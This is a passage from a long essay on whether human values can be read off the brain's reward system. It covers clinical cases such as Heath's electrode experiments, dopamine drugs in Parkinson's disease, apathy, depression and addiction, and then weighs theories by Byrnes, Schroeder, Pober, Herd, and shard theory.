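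Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021, arguing that the brain may not normally compute economic value at all. People could learn directly what to do in each situation, as the actor in an actor-critic system does, or use rules of thumb. A shopper who always buys the cheapest cola only has to compare prices. An economist could still assign each can a value that falls as its price rises, and activity in any part of the shopper's brain that processes prices would correlate with that value. The argument is strongest for familiar choices. It is less clear how learned actions would help someone price her belief in God, which nobody had offered to buy before.

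### Does a choice aim at the activity that accompanies it?

Even if the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contains a common value signal, people may not make choices to produce it. When someone judges which of two lines is longer, activity in her visual system will predict her answer, but she isn't answering to produce that activity. Any brain that chooses by comparing options must be in a different state depending on which option it chooses, whatever the person is trying to achieve.

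Bartra and colleagues found value-related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in 22 of 27 studies of people making decisions, but in only 72 of 140 studies of people receiving outcomes. The activity during a decision occurs before the person chooses, so it can't be what she hopes to get by choosing. She could still be pursuing the activity that comes with the outcome, and the earlier activity could be a forecast of it.

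A woman who gives to a food bank might want hungry people to eat, or she might want the brain activity that comes with having helped. In either case, her striatum could respond when the money arrives, and a stronger response could predict a larger gift. To distinguish the two motives, we could ask whether she would rather pay a smaller amount for a convincing but false report that the food bank had received her donation. She would accept if she only wanted the brain activity but refuse if she wanted people to eat, even though her brain might have responded to the false report exactly as it would to a true one.

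### What can brain data say about welfare?

A person's choices can also go against her own interests, and some economists hope that brain data will show when this happens. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses a model in which someone acts on a mixture of long-term and short-term interests:

U = λu<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)u<sub>S</sub>

Here u<sub>L</sub> is an option's long-term value, u<sub>S</sub> is its short-term value, and λ is the weight the person gives to the long term. Suppose a cigarette is worth −5 to a smoker in the long term and 4 in the short term. If λ is 0.8, the cigarette is worth −3.2 to her and she does not smoke it. If the sight of a lighter lowers λ to 0.3, the cigarette is worth 1.3 and she smokes it.

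Brain data could help distinguish her from a smoker who smokes just as much but has calmly decided that the pleasure is worth the risk. They could also help identify the moments when cues affect her most, which she may not remember accurately. Both uses require a measurement that reliably tracks the quantity in the model, and researchers have to rule out other models that would fit the same data. Zhu adds that researchers must state which standard of welfare they are using, and that any policy based on the data must also deal with fairness and privacy.

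Measuring λ cannot show that the smoker's long-term interests are the ones that count, because that is a judgement about what makes her life go well. Someone who thought a short life full of cigarettes was better could accept all the scan results and still disagree. Most smokers say in surveys that they want to stop. If welfare depends on what people endorse on reflection, those answers are more direct evidence of it than activity in the striatum.

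## What happens to people's aims when the reward system is altered?

Electrodes, dopamine drugs, brain damage and addiction can all alter the reward system. Few researchers have asked patients directly whether they stand by what they now pursue, so most of the evidence comes from what patients did and said while their doctors were studying something else.

### Electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath was especially interested in what he called the septal region, a broad area deep in the front of the brain that includes part of the lower striatum. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, he reported that stimulation there caused some sexual arousal in 54 patients but never an orgasm.

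Heath's best-known patient was B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* describes how he gave B-19 a push-button device that stimulated several parts of his brain. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He protested whenever anyone took the device away.

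Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, wrote that B-19 reported pleasure and euphoria. But those are their words, and they never quoted him saying that the stimulation felt good. BBC's *The science of addiction* notes that he expressed no delight in it, and that Heath wondered whether he was poor at expressing his feelings. The stimulation also made him want sex more. If people want sex only for the activity it causes in the reward system, and the electrode supplied that activity, he should have wanted sex less.

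However, the electrode may have supplied only part of what sex does. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, who could stimulate several points in his own brain over 17 weeks. He most often chose a septal point, which made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, so he had another reason to press it. Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two patients that people will stimulate themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

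Heath was trying to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women. He stimulated B-19's brain while B-19 had sex with a prostitute, and later said that B-19 had a ten-month affair with a married woman. If Heath's account is true, a reward signal might have redirected a very basic desire. But B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he had reason to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear. A later review casts doubt on whether his sexuality changed, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

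Consent was a problem in other Tulane experiments too. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, discuss a 1963 study in which Heath's group put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain. The published report did not state that he had consented or understood the purpose. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, writes that public accounts mostly praised the work for almost twenty years, until critics attacked it in the early 1970s. The consent problems also weaken the evidence, because a patient who never freely agreed to an experiment may not feel free to tell the experimenter that he dislikes its effects.

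A later case gives more evidence of what a patient endorsed. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had treated her chronic pain by implanting an electrode in her thalamus, a structure that relays signals to the cortex. She found that the electrode also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She carried on even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged for help limiting her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

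Her requests for less stimulation suggest that she still cared about other things, although she couldn't act on that concern for long. If she had come to value the stimulation most, she would have had no obvious reason to ask for less of it. But this is only one patient, and the current had effects besides reward. Portenoy and colleagues found that it weakened the left side of her body, impaired her verbal abilities and increased glucose use in both halves of her brain. It may also have relieved her pain.

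More recent patients have often been unable to tell whether the current was on. In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on people whose nucleus accumbens was stimulated to treat depression. One man noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral. He went the day after the operation. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier, before her depression began. The researchers saw no sign that the stimulation itself was pleasant. It seems to have increased these patients' motivation to do things that already interested them, rather than making them want more stimulation.

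Stimulation can also weaken a desire. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who had electrodes implanted in the same area to treat anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but he became less dependent on alcohol. If he had wanted to drink less, the stimulation helped him act on a value he already had.

### Dopamine drugs

Many patients with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex to excess. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, checked 470 patients in Luxembourg for such problems and found them in 15.4 per cent of those who took an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those who did not. Among agonist users, the problems became more common over two years.

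A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease. It found impulse control disorders in 12.7 per cent of the patients and 1.6 per cent of the comparison group. The risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist, which suggests that the drugs are at least partly responsible.

*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found much higher rates. About 45 per cent of patients reported at least one behaviour of this kind, including binge eating (23.2 per cent), compulsive shopping (15.1 per cent), excessive time spent on hobbies (14.7 per cent) and gambling (4.2 per cent). The studies used different measures, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

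In the survey, most of the behaviours were also less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among current users. This can't show that any particular person stopped gambling, because the survey compared different people at one time. But patients who had developed a problem were presumably more likely to come off the drug, which should have raised the rate among former users. Their lower rate therefore suggests that these desires often fade without the drug.

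The drugs seem to affect wanting more than pleasure. Robinson and Berridge report that Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Raising dopamine with L-DOPA, the other main treatment, does not make people rate pleasures more highly, and patients with drug-induced compulsions don't usually report intense pleasure.

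Weak self-control may also contribute. *A circuit-based approach to modulate hypersexuality in Parkinson's disease* tested patients' ability to stop a response with sexual cues present, on and off their medication. The study compared 16 patients with hypersexuality, 17 without it and 17 healthy people. Its results suggest that heightened desire is the main cause, although the hypersexual patients also had a weaker connection between the striatum and a frontal area that helps to stop actions. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, similarly conclude that impulsiveness makes these disorders more severe but does not cause them. However, they assessed each patient only once, so they could not tell whether the impulsiveness or the disorder came first.

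A dopamine agonist acts on the brain wherever the patient is, so the drug alone can't explain why one patient gambles and another buys clothes. Something about the patient or her experience must determine what she pursues. In the Spanish study, patients with these problems were more likely to have had similar ones before. A drug may therefore strengthen an existing interest, or one that happens to be rewarded at the right time, without itself determining the patient's aim.

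These rates don't measure whether patients endorsed their new desires. A man who gambles away his savings may be horrified at himself, while a woman who starts painting for ten hours a day may think her life has improved. Her love of painting could be genuine even if it disappeared when she stopped the drug, since other interests also depend on a healthy brain. A more informative test would be to ask the same patient, on and off the drug, whether she wanted to keep the desire. If she rejected it in both states, it would be hard to call it one of her values. If her answer changed with the dose, the drug might have altered her values, or only her judgement about them.

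### Loss of drive

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, can have the opposite effect. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes a syndrome called loss of psychic self-activation, in which people hardly move or speak on their own. They describe their minds as empty and lose interest in things that used to motivate them. Some have no other cognitive problems. Prompting temporarily restores their activity, but follow-up studies have found little lasting recovery.

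If this happened to the woman who corrects restaurant bills, she might sit beside an incorrect bill all afternoon, yet say when asked that of course she ought to tell the waiter. Her answer could mean that she still values honesty but can't start acting on it. Or she could be saying what she knows honest people do, or what she remembers caring about.

Researchers disagree about how much emotion such patients still feel. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises a proposal by Levy and Dubois that patients still process the emotional side of a situation normally, but only weakly link a reward to the action that would obtain it. On this view, they could keep their values and lack only the drive to act on them. But *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes blunted emotions, a loss of pleasure and only brief reactions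 to emotional events in the same syndrome. If a father felt nothing when his daughter visited and never thought of her between visits, it would be less clear that he still valued her company.

*Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* studied people with a form of frontotemporal dementia, which also causes apathy. The researchers furnished a room with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, but the patients did not approach these things as expected. They may no longer have found them attractive, or they may have found them attractive but been unable to act on that, and putting a reward in front of a patient does not show which explanation is right.

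A better test would ask patients what they would like to do. A man who phones his daughter when told to might only be following an instruction. If he chose to phone her when asked what he would like to do, he would have supplied the aim himself. Giving up something he liked in order to make the call would be even stronger evidence. The success of prompting suggests that these patients haven't simply lost the ability to pursue things, but it doesn't show which of their values remain.

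### Depression

People with depression may also stop doing things they used to care about, without any visible brain damage. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) starts its explanation with how depressed people learn. Many studies have found that they learn less than others from good outcomes, while their learning from bad outcomes is less affected and sometimes stronger.

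The uneven learning that makes some dopamine neurons optimistic and others pessimistic can also model this pattern, with α⁺ as the learning rate for good surprises and α⁻ for bad ones. Suppose visiting a friend has a reward of 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad one, and p is the share of good days. The prediction, V, settles where the corrections balance:

pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻V

If four visits in five are good and the two rates are equal, V settles at 0.8, the true average. If α⁺ falls to 0.05 while α⁻ stays at 0.2, V settles at 0.5. The person then expects much less from seeing her friend, though the friend is as good company as ever and she enjoys the good visits just as much. Botvinick and colleagues point out that researchers have found surprisingly little evidence that depression reduces the immediate pleasure of a reward.

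They connect this pattern to dopamine by citing rodent studies in which prolonged mild stress silences some dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. A general loss of these neurons should weaken learning from bad outcomes as well as good ones. They therefore propose that depression mainly silences the optimistic neurons that Dabney and colleagues described, leaving the pessimistic ones to dominate. They call this selective loss the most speculative part of their theory and present no new experiments to test it.

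If the model is right, depression changes the value function but not necessarily what a person values. A depressed person could expect little from seeing a friend and still think the friendship matters and regret neglecting it. The learning studies don't test this, because they use short tasks with small rewards. A long depression might also change what someone endorses, as well as what they expect.

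### Addiction

Addiction is the clearest evidence that a change in the reward system can make a person pursue something for a long time. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated doses of a drug can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for months or years after the last dose. The person then wants the drug more without liking it more, and may still sincerely want to quit.

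Such wanting comes and goes with circumstances. Flight attendants who smoke typically do not crave a cigarette during a long flight, but they start to crave one as the plane nears its destination, when they will soon be able to smoke.

Some drug-seeking happens without any felt desire. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for cocaine and another for salt water. On one day the cocaine dose was so low that the users felt nothing, and the researchers detected no effect on the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Anyone who inferred their values from their choices would have concluded that they valued a drug they didn't think they were getting.

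People with an addiction may have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase, and they often solve new problems each day to do it. They reason about how to get the drug and adjust when a plan fails, so getting it is an aim in a fairly full sense. The altered reward system has therefore produced more than an unconscious pull or a habit.

Wanting without liking does not explain every addiction. Some people take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other distress, and some heavy drinkers still enjoy alcohol. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) examines whether the theory extends to opioids, which cause strong withdrawal. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) describes the theory as useful but incomplete, because it concentrates on what increases motivation and neglects what normally limits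 it. Drug exposure also affects people differently. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

Many people who keep taking a drug also act on the wish to stop. They go through detoxification and then relapse, sometimes months later, when withdrawal can no longer explain it. Portenoy's patient was similarly divided over her stimulator. These people act on both wishes at different times, so their behaviour alone can't show whether they value using the drug or stimulator more than stopping. What they say when they are calm and know the consequences is better evidence of what they endorse.

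These cases suggest that the reward system can give someone a powerful aim without making it one of her values. People probably reject such aims less often than the cases imply, because doctors are more likely to hear about a desire that causes debt or illness than about one the patient is glad to have. The woman who wanted to go bowling again, for example, had no reason to ask for help stopping.

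## Could values be the reward signal itself, or the brain's prediction of it?

The woman who turned the dial on her brain stimulator all day also begged for help to stop. Her wish to stop needs an explanation as much as her wish to continue. Saying that her reward system produced the compulsion and her separate values produced the plea leaves the wish to stop unexplained. The best case for mapping values onto reward starts with this gap.

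Steven Byrnes, who proposed the innate circuit for salt, thinks a hunger striker's desire for freedom ultimately comes from an innate drive, as her hunger does. Most people would attribute the hunger to her biology, but her stronger desire for freedom to her reason or her better self. Byrnes asks why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If she answers that freedom leads to something else, he asks why she cares about that. He thinks the questions can stop only at something that simply feels good or bad to her, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive. He compares her with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns games by trial and error. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice.

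In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes traces all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to an innate reward function. Some researchers go further with the reward hypothesis, which Haas (2023) cites from Sutton and Barto's textbook in *The Evaluative Mind*. On this hypothesis, an agent's goals amount to getting as much total reward as it can. Engineers choose a program's reward to convey what they want, but nobody chose one for people, so when applied to people the hypothesis is a claim about how brains work. Haas accepts only the weaker claim that minds constantly judge things as better or worse.

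The hunger striker argument is about how people come to care about things, and it doesn't show that they care about reward itself. Someone may have taken up chess because her grandfather praised her first games, and still play without wanting anyone's praise. Byrnes's phrase "directly or indirectly" covers her too, but her case isn't evidence that people value the reward signal.

### How a cake becomes a goal

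Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. According to *Two subsystems*, the learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes fix most of its wiring.

In his theory, the cortex produces a thought, which can be a memory, a plan or an idle image. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls thought assessors, then each forecast a particular innate reaction to it, such as tasting something sweet, getting goosebumps or crying. One of them forecasts valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether the thought is good or bad. The steering circuits usually use this forecast, but they can override it if they have their own information about pain, hunger or another need. A thought with positive valence persists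 and can start to control the muscles, while a thought with negative valence is replaced by another one.

Byrnes gives the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. He expected his first slice to be mildly pleasant. When he bit into it, taste signals went to his cortex and, separately, to his brainstem, where fixed circuits responded strongly. The steering part then corrected the thought assessors, which had predicted too weak a reaction. Because his cortex was representing the idea of himself eating this cake at the time, the assessors learned to predict high valence whenever that idea was active. An inborn response to certain tastes thus became attached to a concept that evolution could not have built in.

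This also explains how he plans to get another slice. Idle thoughts about the cake sometimes lead to thoughts about how to get a slice, which sometimes lead to a definite plan and then to eating it. Suppose that eating the cake has a value of 10 and that each step back keeps 80 per cent of the value. The definite plan then has a value of 8, thinking about how to get a slice 6.4, and the idle thought about 5.1. Valence rises as he moves from the idle thought towards the plan and falls as he drifts back, so the plan tends to stay in his mind.

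A man who feels sick when he phones the bakery finds the thought of ordering a large cake unpleasant, even though he knows he will want it next week. He may order it anyway because he also thinks of himself as someone with foresight, and that thought has a positive valence. Byrnes explains a hunger striker's self-control in a similar way. People associate thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others, so pride and other social instincts have an advantage over hunger when someone makes a promise or plans their life.

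This offers a reward-based account of endorsement, in which a person endorses a desire when the thought of being someone who has it is itself attractive. But valence also depends on how she describes a thing to herself. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes notes that going to the gym can seem good as a way of keeping a New Year's resolution and bad as a visit to somewhere loud, cold and smelly. A record of valence would therefore capture her snap judgement of one description. To learn whether she values exercise, an observer would also need to know what she was thinking and whether her judgement survived further thought.

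Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, applies the theory to shame in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, even though his brainstem has no concept of a scientist or of professional respect. A thought assessor could make this possible by learning which patterns in the cortex usually come before an innate social reaction. A new pattern of the same kind could then trigger the reaction without the brainstem understanding the pattern.

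Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse study that found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if those regions contain many specific instructions and the cortex mostly contains a general way of learning. Other laboratories have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to loneliness and mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

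These findings make it plausible that animals have many innate drives, including social ones, but none of them traces a human value to a particular drive. Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details and thinks that testing it properly would require very large-scale brain mapping. Byrnes says he sometimes wants to do a silly dance in front of a mirror and doesn't know which innate circuit is responsible. The theory is hard to disprove while the list of drives is this incomplete.

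Philosophers also disagree about what valence is. In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues that it represents how good something is for survival and reproduction, rather than being a command, roughly "more of this". If he is right, the valence of a thought can be mistaken, and it represents something most people don't aim at. Few would give up a friend on learning that the friendship did nothing for their reproductive success.

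### Desire as a readiness to learn

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects desire to reward more directly. His book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) argues that the essential feature of a desire is reward-based learning, rather than action or pleasure. His later *Desire* (2006) sorts theories by which of these three they treat as essential.

Two examples give good reason to doubt that action is essential to desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to act without seeming to want anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the opposite case, in which someone wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, so her desire doesn't give her anything to do.

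Pleasure doesn't seem essential either. Juanda Tan's *Can machines have desires?* discusses a study in which people addicted to heroin could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did it for a dose of morphine so small that subjects in a separate study had rated it worthless, but not for salt water.

Schroeder thinks a single brain structure, the dopamine system, causes the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention people associate with desire, and that its job is to produce a learning signal. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober compares this to a light bulb wired to a switch. Perceiving or thinking of the thing flips the switch, and the light is the learning signal. The desire is the wiring, which remains when the light is off, so a mother can want her children to be happy while she is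 asleep.

In a later book, Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile causes a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as approval.

The theory has the odd consequence, noted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a creature could desire sunny days even if it didn't enjoy them, didn't mind clouds and wasn't moved to do anything about the weather. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* objects that he equates two meanings of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person wants, whereas in learning theory it is something that reinforces behaviour. If the two can occur separately, a discovery about reinforcement needn't tell us what desire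 is. They seem to occur separately in the rats that learned to connect one worthless cue with another during dopamine stimulation, because dopamine supported learning about things the rats had no reason to want.

Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Schroeder was wrong to tie them to received reward. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge's reward system might predict a reward of −1 and receive 2, while Homer's predicts 3 and receives 0. On Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs were among them. Pober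 finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer wanted the bar until he tasted it.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, and received reward comes too late to do that. He therefore identifies desires with the reward system's predictions, which differ from conscious beliefs. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of such a prediction.

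Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea that desires are predictions because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and call for different responses. A person should give up the belief if it rains, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire.

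This answer is convincing for desires, but someone can desire a thing and wish she didn't. Neither version of the theory distinguishes the desires she endorses from those she disowns, since the same learning process can produce both. To tell them apart, the theory would need an addition like Byrnes's account of how people think about themselves.

### Values as the critic's estimates

Seth Herd, a computational neuroscientist who now works on AI safety, proposes that a person's values are largely the estimates made by the brain's critic. He thinks "values" may mean almost the same thing for people as in reinforcement learning, except that people's estimates apply to much more abstract ideas. On his account, when someone says she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers dopamine release.

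The critic lets her act on such an idea without working out every meal, friendship and night's sleep that freedom might bring. Chess programs do something similar when they look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is. Herd also cites a 2009 study by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of finding out how much water was coming, even though knowing would not change the amount. The study shows that information can be rewarding, but the information in it was about water. Herd acknowledges there is no direct evidence of how the critic treats abstract ideas.

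Herd argues that people don't sit and think about freedom all day, even if thinking about it is rewarding, because the critic learns to distinguish imagining something from planning to get it. Someone who spends the afternoon dreaming of fresh meat will be hungry in the evening, so the critic will lower its estimate of daydreaming's value. Byrnes adds that daydreams keep some value because they occasionally lead to plans. If one daydream in ten leads to a plan worth 1 and the rest lead nowhere, the estimate settles at 0.1.

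One of Herd's readers objected that a critic this flexible would be too easy to short-circuit, and that people could reward one another with approval for shared beliefs until they had formed a cult. Herd answers that food, pain and other innate rewards always influence people more strongly than abstractions do, and so keep the abstractions in check. The hunger striker is a difficult case for this answer because she refuses food for the sake of an abstraction. Herd could say that she also foresees the shame of giving in, but then the shame would have to outweigh starvation.

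### Would love be only a means?

If everything people value gets its worth from reward, love and science might seem to be mere means, like grinding coffee beans. The critic theory is especially open to this objection because a value function gives high estimates to means as well as ends. Herd applies his theory to subgoals, such as writing one part of a program, and suggests that these may differ only in degree from what people call their values.

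One way to tell them apart is to take away the later reward. Almost everyone who gives up coffee stops grinding beans. But a scientist who learns that her result will bring no money, prize or praise may still want to know whether it is true. Defenders of innate reward can reply that curiosity is an innate drive. But many scientists would refuse a false answer even if it fully satisfied their curiosity, just as a donor would refuse a false report from the food bank.

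Schroeder has a better reply, which resembles Sripada's account of the young Lions fan. A small child's mother often appears just before he is fed and changed. Whether or not he notices that she is useful, reward-based learning makes him want her presence for its own sake.

On this view, love is more than a means, but values are harder to read from the innate circuits, because the child's desire for this particular woman depends on what happened to him. Someone who knew everything about his hypothalamus at birth could predict that he would probably become attached to whoever looked after him, but not who that would be.

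### The machine and the electrode

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while disconnecting them from the real world. Most people say they would refuse to enter it. Their refusal, like a refusal to have an electrode implanted, is a problem for the view that people value the reward signal itself.

Herd thinks that people do pursue reward but are bad at it, because they judge a plan by picturing a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how good these seem. Suppose a woman considering the machine pictures an ecstatic afternoon, worth 10, and her children crying at the door, worth −40. The average is −15, no matter how many ecstatic afternoons would follow. Herd expects people who reason better to be more willing to enter the machine.

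However, she would know nothing of her children's tears once she was inside. They would not reduce her future reward, so a critic that predicted it accurately would ignore them. Herd therefore has to treat her concern as a forecasting error. It is at least as natural to say that she made no error, because she was thinking about her children rather than her own future reward. The two readings imply different responses if the offer guaranteed that her children would be well cared for and wouldn't miss her. On Herd's reading, most of her reluctance should then disappear, though he says he isn't sure how anyone would test whether people aim at reward.

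Another participant replied that many clear-headed people knowingly choose against their own pleasure when something they care about is at stake. Even if clever people were slightly more likely to enter the machine, he argued, that wouldn't make pleasure everyone's real aim. Clever people might also be more likely to enjoy classical music, but that wouldn't mean K-pop fans are trying to enjoy classical music and failing. He added that anyone who plans for pleasure decades away has already learned to put a distant goal ahead of what feels good now, and could use the same ability to pursue something other than pleasure.

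Byrnes's theory explains the refusal without assuming a forecasting error. The brain evaluates the thought of entering the machine with the thought assessors it has now. Leaving her children is a terrible thought to her now, so she drops the plan without having to add up the reward she would receive inside. The theory even allows someone to approve of changing her own innate circuits. A smoker might gladly take a pill that stopped cigarettes from being rewarding, because the thought of being free of them has positive valence.

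The refusal is therefore strong evidence against the view that people value the signal itself, although what they say about an imaginary machine is an imperfect guide to what they would do. The refusal is hardly evidence against the view that reward determines which thoughts a person finds attractive, because on that view the thoughts could be about reward or about her children.

### Heroin before the first dose

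A person who has never taken heroin normally doesn't value it, yet her reward system would respond strongly if she took some. A list of her values based on what excites that system would put heroin near the top. One opponent of Herd's view concluded that her reward circuits alone would not contain enough information to reveal her values. Her lack of interest in heroin depends on what she has learned, and the opponent located that learning in the actor, the part of the brain that selects actions.

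The example raises the same problem for Schroeder as Marge's frog legs. If desires depend on what would be rewarding when received, the woman in the example seems to want heroin already. Schroeder could answer that the drug acts on the reward system chemically, so no representation of heroin drives the learning, at least at first. Pober doesn't need this answer, because the woman's reward system has not yet learned to predict anything good from the drug.

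Herd's own answer is that the brain's critic also evaluates the consequences of taking the drug. When someone considers taking heroin, she imagines withdrawal, theft and squalor, and the critic gives these a very low value. Suppose the high is worth 10 to her, an addiction is worth −100, and she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of becoming addicted. The critic values the plan at 10 − 30, or −20. If she doesn't think of the consequences, it values the plan at 10 and she may try it. Herd agrees that addiction would change the actor, but he thinks it would change the critic too, and probably faster.

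This is a good explanation of why most people stay away from heroin. It also predicts that a drug with the same high and no risk of addiction or harm should appeal to nearly everyone who believes the description. Some people would surely accept it. Others would refuse because they don't want their happiness to come from a drug, and Herd would have to say that their critics also give a low value to that kind of life. He may be right, but then the critic's estimate depends on what a person believes and how she wants to live. An observer who saw only the number −20 couldn't tell whether she feared withdrawal, prison or her mother's disapproval.

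## Could values be something that reward only shapes or gives evidence about?

A woman refuses heroin because of what she fears and how she wants to live. Perhaps those fears and ideals are her values, and reward only helped her form them or find out about them. Three theories develop this idea, and a fourth places some values in the questions a person asks before reward affects the decision.

### Shard theory

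Quintin Pope, who wrote the reply about ice cream, and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. CHAI summarises it as the idea that human values are influences on decisions that become active only in certain situations. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. They argue that genes can't specify most values directly, because each brain forms its idea of death or friendship in its own way, and an inborn circuit couldn't be wired in advance to respond to the right cells. They conclude that the inborn part must be simple and the rest must be learned.

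Suppose a baby happens to get some juice. The sugar triggers the reward signal, which strengthens whatever thinking came just before, such as the impulse to grab a pouch within reach, so the baby is more likely to grab one next time. Later he learns to cross the room towards a pouch, and then to look for one where he last saw it, because these steps lead to the grabbing that already works. He ends up with a set of learned tendencies that become active when something suggests juice and that all lead towards it, but none of them has to be about reward.

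The strengthening is probably crude. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview, suggests that the brain might strengthen whatever new activity began in the last 30 seconds or so. A baby who cries until someone brings a lollipop would then become more inclined both to cry and to reach for the lollipop. Chance movements would get stronger too, but they don't reliably come before later rewards, so they wouldn't develop much further. A child would therefore come to pursue many things that have accompanied reward.

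The theory offers an explanation of why people hide biscuits from themselves, an example Pope discussed in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. If biscuits were always worth 3 to someone and fitness 5, she would leave the biscuits alone wherever they were, and hiding them would be pointless. But suppose seeing the packet makes the biscuits worth 8 to her. While she is thinking about her fitness, she has a good reason to put the packet where she won't see it.

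However, cue-triggered wanting, like the flight attendants' craving for a cigarette near landing, explains this equally well. Hiding the biscuits also requires people to predict their own behaviour, and they often get it wrong. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) describes research by Loran Nordgren and colleagues, who found that people who have recently eaten overestimate their ability to resist temptation. Someone might buy chocolates after lunch to save for Christmas, then open them the same night. This happens partly because they misjudged their self-control, although it looks like a conflict between two values.

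Shard theory also gives an account of reflection. In the overview's example, a student turns down a place at a top law school because she thinks life there would make her more selfish, even though the salary would help with her other aims. She uses her present values to decide which of them will grow stronger. The overview explains the refusal of heroin in the same way. The woman refuses because a life on heroin wouldn't serve the things she cares about now, whereas the critic theory attributes her refusal to a low estimate of future reward.

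The theory's supporters disagree about how unified a person's values could become. According to the overview, shards that worked together perfectly would produce nearly the same behaviour as a single ranking of all possible outcomes. Pope told AXRP that he used to expect something similar but now thinks it would take far too much computation. A person would have to predict every situation she would ever face to give each influence its proper weight.

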